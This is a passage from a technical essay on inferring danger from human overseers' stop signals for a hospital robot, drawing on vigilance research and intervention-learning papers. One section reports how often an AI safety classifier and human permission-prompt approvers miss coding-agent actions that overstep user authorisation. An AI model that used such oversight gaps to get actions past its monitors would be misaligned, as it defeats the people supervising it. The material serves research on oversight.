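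The single accuracy score misrepresents both Ben and Cleo. If the program knew only that Ben is right 74% of the time, it would multiply the odds by 2.8 for his stops and by 0.35 for his silences. For Cleo, at 70%, it would use 2.4 and 0.42. It would therefore lose most of the information in Ben's silences and more than half the weight of Cleo's stops.

The same trade-off appears when the overseer is an AI monitor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews the coding agent's actions in two stages. The first is a quick filter instructed to err on the side of blocking, and the second rechecks whatever the filter flagged, with an instruction to reason carefully. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of actions that overstepped what the user had authorised. The two stages together blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but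 missed 17% of the overstepping ones. On these figures, a block by the filter alone multiplies the odds of danger by about 11, and a block by the full system multiplies them by about 200. When an action is allowed, the odds are divided by about 14 for the filter alone but only about 6 for the full system. The exact ratios are uncertain because the miss rates come from just 52 real cases. The second stage also reasons more carefully, so the difference isn't purely one of caution.

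A confusion matrix, with its separate hit and false-alarm rates, would be enough to produce the table above, but it would hold only for situations about as dangerous as the ones it came from. The three traits also predict what an overseer will do when the danger is greater or smaller, and those predictions are needed to tell a lenient overseer from an inattentive one.

### Telling leniency from inattention

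A lenient overseer might never look away from the screen but have less skill than Cleo (k = 0.66) and a much higher threshold (τ = 0.98). At the two danger levels used so far, this overseer would behave exactly as Cleo does.

| Apparent danger x | Cleo stops (k = 1, τ = 0, v = 0.6) | The lenient overseer stops (k = 0.66, τ = 0.98, v = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| +1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +2 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
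| +3 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| +4 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

More data from ordinary cases can't separate the three traits, because those cases give only two rates, but severe cases can. As the danger grows, anyone who is watching will eventually press stop, so the lenient overseer's stop rate climbs towards 1. Cleo's can't rise above 0.6, because she can't respond to danger when she isn't looking. Her stop rate in severe cases is therefore a direct estimate of v. Dividing her other two rates by 0.6 gives 0.84 and 0.16, the same as Ada's, so there is nothing wrong with Cleo's judgement.

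The difference matters for both the robot's operation and the hospital's management. If the robot is heading for a stairwell at x = +3, Cleo stays silent 40% of the time and the lenient overseer 9% of the time. The hospital could give Cleo shorter shifts and talk to the lenient overseer about standards.

Severe cases are rare in hospitals that use robots, so someone may have to plant them, for example by adding a recording of a robot rolling towards a stairwell to the live feed. If Cleo catches 12 of 20 such tests, that result is about 900 times more likely for someone with her traits than for the lenient overseer, so only a few tests are needed. This assumes that everyone would recognise the planted danger as severe and that the tests look real.

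### Attention during a long watch

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory study of how well people keep watch for brief, occasional signals. Their detection rate fell as the watch went on, and the decline was robust after the first half hour. Psychologists now call this the *vigilance decrement*. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the next 75 years of research. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A hospital should therefore rotate Cleo off the screen rather than rely on reminders to concentrate.

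Researchers have argued ever since about which trait declines. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that observers' criteria become stricter over time, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found, in a different task, that sensitivity falls. John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed the evidence in the 1970s and mostly favored the criterion explanation. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found that sensitivity declined in the great majority of their 138 experimental conditions.

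Part of that decline may be an artefact. A stricter criterion should lower both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, but observers in these experiments make so few false alarms that the false-alarm rate can barely fall. Only the hit rate drops noticeably, which shows up in the calculation as a loss of sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues tested this explanation by asking people to spot words for four-legged animals. For one group they added lures, words for animals without four legs, which drew more false alarms. When they calculated sensitivity from hits and from false alarms on the lures alone, it no longer declined, although the criterion still became stricter. Klein and Feltmate accept that the artefact is real, but consider it unwarranted to reject every finding of lower sensitivity because of it.

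Neither camp had allowed for lapses, although two researchers had pointed out in 1963 that observers also decide whether to attend to the display at all. Klein and Feltmate note that a stretch with no responses is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity, as with Cleo in the table above. A more recent experiment varied the strength of the signal and fitted a curve to each person's responses, much as the three-trait model would. All three traits worsened between the early and late parts of the watch. When other researchers applied the method to a larger data set, they found evidence of lapses rather than a loss of sensitivity. The cause of the decrement is still in dispute, according to the September 2026 editorial *Advances in vigilance research* by Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek.

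The dispute matters in practice for a program that learns from stops. Suppose Ada is two hours into her shift. If her vigilance has dropped to 0.6, her stops still multiply the odds of danger by 5.3, but her silences now provide as little evidence as Cleo's. If her threshold has instead risen to 0.5, her stops become stronger evidence, multiplying the odds by about 10, and her silences multiply them by 0.33. Either way, silence deserves less weight late in a shift than early on, but the right weight for a late stop depends on which trait has changed. To help determine that, the planted tests should include harmless situations that look alarming as well as severe dangers, because the calculation needs the false alarms that such near-misses produce.

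### Rare dangers

People also miss a much larger share of targets when targets become rare, even though each one is just as visible as before, as the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people miss 40% or more in some experiments in which a tenth or fewer of the images contain a target, and reported miss rates reach 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Targets are rarer still in breast-cancer screening, where *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports only three or four cancers for every 1,000 women. Overseeing a delivery robot is more like Mackworth's task than reading X-rays is, because the robot keeps moving while an X-ray stays on the screen until the radiologist has finished with it.

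Hit rates measured in training, where perhaps half of the clips are dangerous, will therefore overstate how often every overseer catches danger when it is rare. It is less clear which trait to adjust. The early explanation was that people who rarely see a target shift their criterion and become biased towards answering "nothing there". *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested another explanation. Sixty people searched for a T among Ls on 1,420 screens. The T appeared on 10% of screens for some and on 50% for the others. After a quarter of the screens, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. People missed the T more often when their minds had wandered. Once the researchers took this into account, the target's rarity added little to their predictions.

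That would make the rare-target problem mostly a matter of v rather than τ. But Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably also has some direct effect, partly because some competing statistical models fitted almost equally well, and partly because a pure mind-wandering account would be hard to reconcile with two decades of earlier results. They also suspect that their questions kept people more alert than usual, so the true effect of mind wandering could be larger.

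Planted tests reduce the problem as well as measuring it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for rare Ts. Some of them got 50 extra screens scattered among 250 real ones, each containing a T that the program pointed out afterwards. These students missed fewer Ts on the real screens than they did without the extra ones. Airports in many countries use a similar system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to retrain.

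This is good for safety but makes measurement harder, because the tests change the behavior the hospital wanted to measure. Cleo's v will probably be higher during a week of planted tests than during a week without them. The benefit is also narrow. In a second experiment, with two kinds of target, people improved most on whichever kind appeared more often in the tests. Planting only stairwell tests would therefore probably improve overseers' performance mainly on stairwells.

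It is also unclear whether such tests improve skill or just make people more cautious. Becker and colleagues saw no increase in false alarms and attribute the effect to greater sensitivity, but false-alarm rates were around 1%, so a small shift in the criterion might be hard to detect. False alarms did increase in an earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, which inserted the extra targets in bursts.

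### Responsiveness to severity

Skill in the model means the chance of a stop rises steeply with the danger. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) measures something close to this among people who rate content for safety from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). It checks two properties of their scores against a reference that labels each item safe or unsafe. *Ordering* means that items a rater scores higher are more likely to be unsafe, so a larger share of the items scored 3 are unsafe than of those scored 2. *Discrimination* is the chance that a random unsafe item gets a higher score than a random safe one.

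A stop button allows only two scores, so discrimination reduces to the hit rate times (1 − false-alarm rate). This gives 0.71 for Ada, 0.49 for Ben and 0.46 for Cleo, so the nervous overseer and the absent one again get similar scores. A finer scale, such as one with "slow down" as well as "stop", would reveal more about an overseer's skill.

Mishra and colleagues applied the measures to ratings of AI-generated images, comparing raters grouped by ethnicity, age and gender. Groups of Latinx and East Asian raters had the lowest scores for ordering when measured against labels from experts who followed written guidelines, but they discriminated about as well as the other groups. When the researchers compared the same ratings with the judgement of all the other raters instead, groups of Black raters scored lowest on both measures. The researchers suggest that the crowd's judgement may not capture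 severity as historically marginalised groups perceive it, and that the experts' guidelines may have captured it better.

They also analysed ratings from a collection of 107,620 online comments. Raters aged 18 to 24 tracked the crowd's view of severity best, possibly because they knew the slang, which would be skill in the ordinary sense. Raters to whom religion was important scored lower on ordering, but it is much less clear that they were making mistakes. Mishra and colleagues warn against using low scores to exclude any group.

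The warning applies to Dev. The three-trait model assumes all overseers see the same x. At the bedside, Dev sees +1 where the other three see −1, and no setting of k, τ or v can represent that, because he behaves exactly like Ada everywhere else. If the other three supplied the reference, his responsiveness would drop, just as his estimated reliability does in the Dawid-Skene model.

### What records of people watching AI agents show

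The psychological experiments used letters, clocks and flashes of light. Records of people supervising AI agents more closely resemble hospital work, but they usually lack the deliberately planted dangers that would make it possible to distinguish an overseer's skill, caution and vigilance.

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* uses CowCorpus, a data set of 400 web-browsing sessions in which 20 people each did 20 tasks with an agent. The researchers set ten of each person's tasks, and the person chose the other ten. The researchers measured how often and how late in the task each person intervened, how many steps they took themselves, and how often they handed control back. A clustering algorithm then sorted the people into four groups, a number the researchers had chosen in advance. "Hands-on" users stepped in often, and "collaborative" users stepped in selectively and handed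 control back. "Takeover" users stepped in rarely and late, then usually finished the job themselves. "Hands-off" users hardly ever stepped in. The 20 people's habits clearly differed, even though they were all between 20 and 30 years old and doing errands such as looking for flights.

The researchers next trained language models to predict when a user would intervene. They excluded hands-off users from both the training and the test data because this group's records contained no interventions to predict. That is reasonable if the goal is to predict interventions, but it removes the people whose silence is hardest to interpret. A hands-off user may be lenient, satisfied or not watching. A model trained only on people who do intervene cannot distinguish these cases and might treat the silence as approval.

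CowCorpus also provides a real example of how accurate an overseer who never intervenes can appear. A rule that always predicted "no intervention" was right on 85.3% of steps, the same as the best trained model. The trained model was still more useful because it anticipated about a fifth of the interventions, which the rule never did.

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code permission prompts compares with 93% in Anthropic's post on building auto mode. Neither figure measures attention. Suppose all the prompts were safe and users rejected 3% of them. In the three-trait model, someone who reads every prompt with k = 1 and τ = 0.88 would reject that many, and so would someone with Ada's skill and threshold who reads only 19% of them. The first would reject a dangerous command 55% of the time and the second 16% of the time. The same users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, according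 to Anthropic, so they don't approve everything. But a person may reject a plan out of taste, and longer documents may get more attention.

Anthropic tested 1,053 paid testers in a practice environment by planting a clearly dangerous command in one permission prompt partway through the session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which looks like a vigilance decrement. The automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its block rate didn't change with the length of the session.

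If the commands were as obvious as the company believes, the 13.6% is a rough estimate of average vigilance. But some testers may have noticed the command and let it through, since they weren't working on their own code and had little to lose. Others may not have understood it, which would be a lack of skill. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the result is equally consistent with a group in which everyone reads about one prompt in seven and a group in which one person in seven reads everything and the rest read nothing. A program that has to decide how much to trust a particular overseer's silence therefore needs several tests of that overseer.

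Interruptions are closer to stops, since the user has to act without a prompt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupt Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of sessions in which users approve all actions automatically rises from about 20% to over 40%. Anthropic plausibly interprets the combination as a sign of active monitoring, and the rise in interruptions counts against the idea that experienced users have stopped looking.

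Experienced users' higher interruption rate doesn't measure their vigilance. The company notes that they may take on harder tasks, which would need more interruptions at any level of attention, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each action, which leaves them less reason to interrupt. A lower threshold for interrupting would also raise the rate, as would people who dislike supervising an agent giving up before they become experienced. Nobody recorded whether the user was watching in the 91% of turns without an interruption.

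## When a stop comes and what it refers to

Suppose the robot passes close to a parked bed, rounds a corner and is rolling towards a wet patch of floor when Ada presses stop. In the log, the robot halts in an ordinary stretch of corridor. To learn from this, the program has to infer which moment Ada was responding to and whether she pressed stop because of danger. She may have foreseen a skid on the wet floor, reacted late to the near miss with the bed, or stopped the robot to let a porter past.

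### Stops that anticipate danger

Poletti and colleagues assume that overseers look ahead. In their model, the chance of a stop in state s, while the agent follows policy π, is

P(stop | s, π) = 1 − exp(−α E[Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t)])

The sum runs over future steps, starting with the current one at t = 0. The term c(s_t, a_t) is the danger of the action the agent will take t steps from now. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the overseer's, not the robot's. It multiplies a danger t steps away by γ^t, so later dangers count less. E averages over the futures the policy could produce. The parameter α scales the total. Tschiatschek, Poletti and Testolin (2023) call it the supervisor's "worriedness" in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback*, a poster on the same work. The function 1 − exp(−…) turns the result into a probability, which is 0 when the overseer expects no danger and approaches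 1 as the expected danger grows.

The formula can also use the policy the overseer believes the robot is following. An overseer who doesn't know that the robot always brakes before wet floors will stop it even when it was about to brake.

For example, the robot starts 30 steps from a wet floor with c = 1, and nothing else on its route is dangerous. When it is n steps away, the expected sum is γ^n, so the chance of a stop at that step is 1 − exp(−αγ^n).

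| α | γ | Chance of a stop 5 steps away | 2 steps away | On the wet floor | Distance by which most runs have ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 1 step |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 3 steps |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 8 steps |

A larger α makes a stop more likely at every distance. A larger γ leaves the chance of a stop on the wet floor unchanged but makes the overseer worry about the floor from further away. Both changes make the typical stop come earlier.

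The formula does not include reaction time. If two steps pass between the decision and the halt, the overseer in the top row typically halts the robot one step beyond the wet floor. The overseer with α = 4 halts it one step short, and the one with γ = 0.8 halts it six steps short. A program that marked the halting place as dangerous would therefore mark three different dry parts of the corridor.

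With a suitable γ, the model can attribute an early stop to the danger ahead, but it can't attribute a late stop to a danger already passed, because its sum includes only future steps. Once the robot has crossed the wet floor, the predicted chance of a stop is zero, so the learner has to attribute a late stop to some other danger further along the corridor.

How dangerous the floor is also remains ambiguous, because α multiplies c, so doubling one and halving the other leaves every prediction unchanged. A program that assumed α = 1 for everybody would infer that the hospital becomes more dangerous whenever Ben is on duty. Unlike the three-trait model, the formula also doesn't account for an overseer who isn't watching.

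Poletti and colleagues tested the learning method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for safe reinforcement learning research. The agent had to reach a goal in a plane with five fixed hazards. It first spent 500 epochs (rounds of training) learning to reach the goal quickly, with no reason to avoid the hazards. It then had 100 interactions with a simulated teacher, who gave ten pieces of feedback in each, using α = 1 and γ = 0.8. The agent used the stops and silences to estimate how much each feature of its surroundings contributed to danger.

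The researchers compared the agent that received feedback with agents that had trained for 500, 2,500 and 5,500 epochs without it. Over ten episodes of 10,000 steps each, the agent with feedback collected about five times as much reward as the best of the others and violated fewer constraints. Reaching a hazard reset the environment, so some of the extra reward probably came from fewer interruptions. The simulated teacher followed the formula exactly, so the result shows that the inference can work when the formula is right.

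To test whether the formula matches human behavior, the researchers asked 100 volunteers to judge nine videos. Each showed 5,000 time steps of an agent that had not learned about the hazards and hit at most one of them. The volunteers said whether they would stop the agent and, if so, at which time step. The researchers kept α at 1 and tried γ values of 0.7, 0.9, 0.97 and 0.98. The median human stopping time was close to at least one of the formula's predicted times in every video except the second.

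This is a fairly easy test. The best γ could differ from video to video, even though it is supposed to be a property of the overseer, and a median hides differences between volunteers. People who choose a time step from a recording are also under no time pressure, so the survey is better evidence of when people would want an agent to stop than of when they would manage to press the button.

### Stops that come late

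Reaction time is easier to define for drivers of partly automated cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover studies, defines it as the time between the car's request to take over and the driver's first conscious input. A hospital overseer gets no request, so the log contains only the time of the stop. Planted tests can supply the start time, because the hospital knows when the fake stairwell appeared on the screen.

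Slow reactions are only one cause of delay. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) collected takeovers from people supervising a simulated car. Sometimes the supervisor didn't react in time. Sometimes they saw the mistake developing but seemed to wait in case the car recovered, and sometimes they took over too late to prevent a crash. Reaction times measured in planted tests wouldn't account for deliberate waiting.

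Delayed interventions are less useful for learning. In a simulated humanoid task with a programmed expert, Zhu and colleagues used the same learning method on data sets of equal size with short, average and long delays. The average reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,343 with long ones, and the agent failed about three times as often.

A common remedy is to mark every step in a fixed window before the intervention as bad. Spencer and colleagues used a window of 15 steps. Zhu and colleagues found that a long window mixes harmless moments with bad ones. Marking all of the last 30 steps as bad worked poorly, as did marking only the last five as bad and the rest as good. They settled on counting only moments outside the 30-step window as good. On a simulated motorway, every test run with this method still ended early because the car crashed or left its proper place on the road.

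Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, explain the problem with using one label for many moments. Their evaluator marks a whole stretch of behaviour as unsafe if any moment in it was unsafe, and every moment in the stretch gets that label. The estimated chance that a moment is safe is then the share of its appearances that fall in safe stretches. Suppose the corridor by the lifts appears in 30 stretches marked unsafe because of what happened at the loading bay, and in 10 safe ones. Its estimated chance of being safe is 10/40, or 0.25. Because this is below one half, the program forbids the corridor even though it is harmless.

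Chirra and colleagues expect such mistakes to become rarer with more data or shorter stretches, but only labels for single moments rule them out. A robot that has already learned to avoid the corridor also won't make the uneventful trips that would show that the corridor is safe. The errors are at least on the side of caution, since Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy that is safe by the learned standard is also safe by the true one.

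That guarantee depends on the unsafe moment falling within the period marked as unsafe. If Ada stops the robot three seconds after it nearly hits a bed, a program that marks only the last second as unsafe will record the near miss as safe. Tschiatschek and colleagues' algorithm would do this because it stores every moment before the stop as safe.

Zhu and colleagues instead ask the expert how late each intervention was, using four coarse labels:

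1. The car had made only a minor mistake.
2. It had made a serious one, such as a mistake that would cause a crash within ten steps.
3. The run was about to end without immediate action.
4. The car had already crashed or was beyond saving.

The labels indicate how much error the expert tolerated before acting. If the expert acted only in a critical state, the preceding stretch must have contained more error than any stretch the expert let pass while at least as strict. The program learns a danger score for each moment so that the stretches' total scores follow this order. A harmless moment that also appears in many uneventful stretches should therefore receive a low score.

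With this method, 34% of motorway runs ended early, compared with 83% to 85% for three methods that ignored delay. The share was 58% when the lateness labels were less accurate. The improvement was smaller at a roundabout (24%, against 30% for the next-best method) and at an intersection (40% against 44%). The method also relied on examples of the expert's own driving to calibrate the danger score, and without that calibration 99% of motorway runs ended early. Stops provide no such examples, so the results may not carry over to a robot that learns from stops alone.

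With measured reaction times, a program could avoid choosing a fixed window at all. Suppose planted tests show that Ada's stops come one second after a hazard appears in a quarter of cases, two seconds after in half and three seconds after in a quarter. Three seconds before a stop, the robot passed a doorway; two seconds before, a trolley; and one second before, bare floor. On timing alone, the trolley gets half of the blame. If earlier runs suggest that the doorway is only a tenth as dangerous as either of the others, the program multiplies the two kinds of evidence:

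doorway : trolley : bare floor = 0.25 × 0.1 : 0.5 × 1 : 0.25 × 1

The program then assigns 3% of the blame to the doorway, 65% to the trolley and 32% to the bare floor. This is like the expectation step in the Dawid-Skene model, except that the hidden variable is a moment instead of a label. This method works only if Ada was reacting to something that had already happened. If she was anticipating a skid, the place to blame is on floor that the robot never reached, and the program needs the robot's planned route to find it.

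### Stops that have nothing to do with danger

Suppose the robot waits behind a linen trolley for 40 seconds, and Ada stops it so that a porter can move the trolley. In Poletti and colleagues' model, every stop is a sign of danger, so the program adds a penalty for waiting behind trolleys. This is worse than learning nothing from the stop, because waiting was safe and the robot may now learn to squeeze past trolleys instead.

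People often step in when a robot stalls. In a study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, eight participants each did one run on each of three tasks, and took over when the robot's progress had flattened or reversed. The researchers turned this finding into a rule for simulating people. The rule compares the robot's current estimated closeness to success with the estimate from k steps earlier. If the improvement is below a threshold δ, the simulated person steps in with one probability, and otherwise with another. The researchers chose k and δ to fit the interventions recorded in the 24 runs, and used the same values for every person and task.

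On data held back from the fitting, the rule caught 61% of the moments when people intervened, but only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted were real. Random guessing at the rate participants intervened scored 8.4% on both measures, while a rule based only on the quality of the robot's current action scored 45% and 11%. A lack of progress therefore predicts interventions better than a poor action does.

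The researchers also checked whether simulated people would lead to the same choice of learning method as real ones. Four participants supervised six methods on two tasks, and the researchers ranked the methods by their final success rates. Simulations with the progress rule gave exactly the same ranking, but simulations with the two alternatives did not. The progress rule is therefore useful for comparing methods, but matching the ranking doesn't show that it explains why a particular person intervened.

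These were corrective takeovers in manipulation tasks, not safety stops. According to the paper, participants intervened when they judged the robot unsuccessful or making too little progress. If they were instructed to do so, the instructions partly explain the result. Still, the study shows that a program can't assume an intervention means danger when the people watching are also responsible for completing the task.

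Similar reasons appear in other records. According to *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, 32% of users' interruptions of Claude Code were to supply missing context or corrections, and 17% were because it was slow, hanging or doing too much. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Participants mostly said they stepped in because the robot was stuck, retracing its route or exploring inefficiently.

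Jiang and colleagues' experiment makes overseers easier to compare because everyone watched identical recordings up to the moment they intervened. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced operators. The experienced operators knew that the robot sometimes freed itself and gave it time to do so. In the three-trait model, the novices would look more cautious, although the real difference may be how well they knew the robot. Asking people how confident they were would not have revealed who was reliable either. Among the 19 who answered, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, experienced operators at 6.8 and intermediates at 4.2, yet the robot did not explore a significantly larger area after the novices' interventions than it did on its own.

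Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, put the overseer's expectations of the robot into a formula. A person intervenes when their own action would be enough of an improvement on what they expect the robot to do:

P(intervene) = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − effort)

The full model averages this over the actions the person might take. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a kitchen counter. Suppose the jar is glass, the person's own action is worth 5, the robot's expected action is worth 3, and intervening takes an effort of 1. The chance of an intervention is then Φ(1) = 0.84. If the jar is plastic, less is at stake. With the person's action worth 3.5 and the robot's still worth 3, the chance falls to Φ(−0.5) = 0.31. If intervening takes an effort of 3 instead of 1, the chance is only Φ(−1) = 0.16 even for the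 glass jar. A person may therefore not intervene only because the stop button is too far away.

In the user study, ten people supervised a real robot arm that had to push an eight-sided block through the matching hole in a box. To learn what the robot could do, each person first watched it make three attempts. After that, they could take over at any time. The model predicted interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than a rule that always predicted no intervention. The comparison with that rule was meaningful because people intervened 30–40% of the time.

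Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model uses only the current state, so it doesn't account for someone who waits to see whether a failure will fix itself. Teegavarapu and colleagues' results suggest this is a serious omission. Korkmaz and Bıyık also assume that people predict the robot's behaviour accurately. Their "value" covers speed as well as safety, so a stalled robot and a dangerous one can produce the same chance of an intervention, and the formula may predict when Ada will act but not why.

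It is unclear whether trust in the robot makes people intervene sooner or later. Zhu and colleagues expect people to intervene later as the robot improves, because they trust it to recover from small mistakes. But Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, report that in their earlier study people intervened sooner when the robot seemed more competent, sometimes unnecessarily. A delay measured for Ada in the robot's first month may therefore be inaccurate by the sixth month.

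### What to record with each stop

A more precise timestamp won't settle these questions. Wang and colleagues found that adding timing to the positions of people's physical corrections helped a robot guess early where the person wanted it to go, but did little to make the learned task constraints more precise. Those constraints concerned where a gripper should end up rather than what was dangerous, but the hospital robot has the same basic problem.

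The most useful addition to a stop signal is the overseer's reason for it. One approach is to instruct overseers to stop the robot for only one reason. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a person ends a run only when it becomes unsafe, and the system learns to give warnings that catch a chosen fraction of future errors. This is simple, but the hospital also needs a way to halt a robot that is merely stuck. If overseers use the same button for both, the system will learn to warn about stalls too. Separate buttons for "danger" and "stuck" would take no longer to press. The overseer should be able to choose both afterwards, since a stall can itself be dangerous, as when the robot blocks a fire exit.

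Overseers should also say whether they stopped the robot early, on time or late, as Jiang and colleagues asked their participants to do after each scenario. One experienced operator admitted that the robot would probably have corrected itself, which is useful to know before a program learns from the intervention. These questions needn't distract anyone during a run, because the expert can label lateness after all the data has been collected, as Zhu and colleagues point out. Memories of a particular stop will fade, though, so the expert may need a recording to review.

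The log should keep the robot's planned route and a window of moments before the stop, long enough to cover the overseer's slowest usual reaction. The program should treat the moments in that window as undecided, not safe. It also needs each overseer's reaction times, measured with planted tests that are repeated as the robot changes.

If Ada then reports that she stopped the robot only because it was stuck, the program can leave its estimate of danger unchanged. It still can't treat the run as a safe, completed one, because nobody knows what the robot would have done after the trolley moved.

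## Estimating overseers and dangers when the first stop ends the run

If a program counts the other three overseers' silence as misses when Ada stops the robot at a wet floor, it will underrate everyone slower than she is. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long events take to happen, has a better way to count. Medical statisticians have the same problem with causes of death, because when a patient dies of a heart attack, no one can observe when cancer would have killed them. They call such mutually exclusive events *competing risks*. *A review on competing risks methods for survival analysis* (Monterrubio-Gómez, Constantine-Cooke and Vallejos, 2022) describes how to model them.

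### What the first stop hides

Suppose the robot is trailing a loose cable along a corridor and will keep going until someone stops it. Ada and Cleo are on duty, and in any second, if nobody has pressed yet, Ada presses with a chance of 0.5 and Cleo with a chance of 0.3. This chance is an overseer's *hazard*. The three-trait model gives these values when the apparent danger is at the threshold Ada and Cleo share. Ada's hazard is then Φ(0) = 0.5, and Cleo's is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 because she is watching only 60% of the time.

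| What happens | Chance in any one second | Share of events that end this way |
|---|---|---|
| Only Ada presses | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 54% |
| Only Cleo presses | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 23% |
| Both press | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 23% |
| Neither presses | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | the event continues |

Cleo is on record in about 46% of these events, and half of those are ties with Ada. A label model would therefore put her hit rate at 46%. But if she were alone, she would eventually stop every event, and she would still be silent after ten seconds in only 3% of them. The 46% also depends on her partner's hazard. It would be 35% if that hazard were 0.8, and 81% if it were 0.1.

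A better estimate divides an overseer's presses by the time in which they could have pressed. Across 1,000 of these events, Ada and Cleo watch about 1,540 seconds of danger. Cleo presses 462 times, so her hazard is 462/1,540 = 0.30 per second. Ada presses 769 times, which gives 0.50. A quicker partner would reduce Cleo's presses and her time in the same proportion, so her estimate wouldn't change. If Ada presses first, Cleo's record for that event ends there. Monterrubio-Gómez and colleagues describe the same procedure for causes of death, fitting a separate model for each cause and treating deaths from other causes as censored.

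Censoring gives wrong answers to some other questions. *Competing Risks* (2025) shows that treating competing events as ordinary censoring biases estimates of how likely an event is, and that the errors differ between groups. Cleo's hazard implies an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) that she would stop the robot within five seconds if she were alone, assuming she watches the same way with and without Ada. With Ada on duty, the chance that a stop by Cleo is recorded in that time is only 46%.

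The count also assumes that Cleo's lapses are brief. Suppose instead that her phone calls last minutes, so she watches 60% of the events as closely as Ada does and misses the rest entirely. Alone, she would stop only 60% of the events. With Ada also on duty, Cleo's stop would be recorded in 40% of them, and the count would give her a hazard of 0.25, which wrongly implies that she would eventually stop every event. The model therefore needs a hidden state, watching or not watching, that tends to persist from one second to the next.

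### The likelihood of a run

To estimate everyone's hazards together, the program needs the *likelihood*, which is the chance that the model gives to what the log records. For a single cause, as Alghamdi (2008), in *Discrete Lifetime Data*, sets out, the chance that an event comes at second k is the hazard at k times the chance of no event in each earlier second. With several overseers, the likelihood of a run that ends at second T is

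L = ∏ h_j(T) × ∏ [1 − h_j(t)]

The first product covers the overseers who pressed at T. The second product covers each time an overseer on duty could have pressed but didn't, including at T. For example, if nobody presses in the first second and only Ada presses in the next, the likelihood is 0.5 for her silence, times 0.5 for her press, times 0.7 × 0.7 for Cleo's silence in both seconds, or about 0.12. Off-duty overseers add no factors, and a run that nobody stops has only the second product.

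Cleo's silence here contributes a factor of 0.49. A label model built on the fact that she eventually stops every trailing cable would assign her silence a probability of zero and would have to label the cable harmless.

Each hazard depends on the overseer's skill, threshold and vigilance, and on the apparent danger x at that second. The constraint function supplies x, which can include danger further along the route, as in Poletti and colleagues' formula. But the scale of x has to change. Ada's 16% false-alarm rate applied to whole situations. If she had a 16% chance of pressing in every second of a quiet corridor, she would stop nearly every run within half a minute. For her to stop only 5% of 200-second runs, a quiet corridor must score about −3.5.

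These methods work only if the log records who pressed and who was watching. From the stop times alone, we could tell only that someone presses with a chance of 0.65 per second, which two overseers with hazards of 0.41 each would also produce. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which trained policies on up to 96 robots, illustrates current practice. In an early stage, human operators watch the robots and take over when necessary. The system marks each frame as controlled by the policy or by a human, and learns from all operators' corrections in the same way. It ignores the first moments of each takeover, when an operator may hesitate, and leaves out the samples in each batch that fit the policy worst. The paper points out that a poor fit doesn't show that the operator was wrong. The operator's record elsewhere would help determine whether they were.

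### An estimation loop

The program can estimate the dangers and the overseers in turn, as expectation-maximisation does with labels:

1. Give every overseer the same traits, and start from a rough constraint function, perhaps based on the hospital's written rules.
2. Use the current hazards to calculate how probable it is that each stretch of a run was dangerous, given the stops and silences of everyone on duty.
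3. Refit each overseer's traits. In the simplest case, divide their presses by their seconds of watching, with each second weighted by its probability of danger, and do the same for safe seconds. Pull the estimates for rarely seen overseers towards the group's average.
4. Refit the constraint function so that it predicts the probabilities from step 2 from features such as speed and distance to the nearest person.
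5. Return to step 2, with the new constraint function as the starting belief about danger, and continue until the estimates stop changing.

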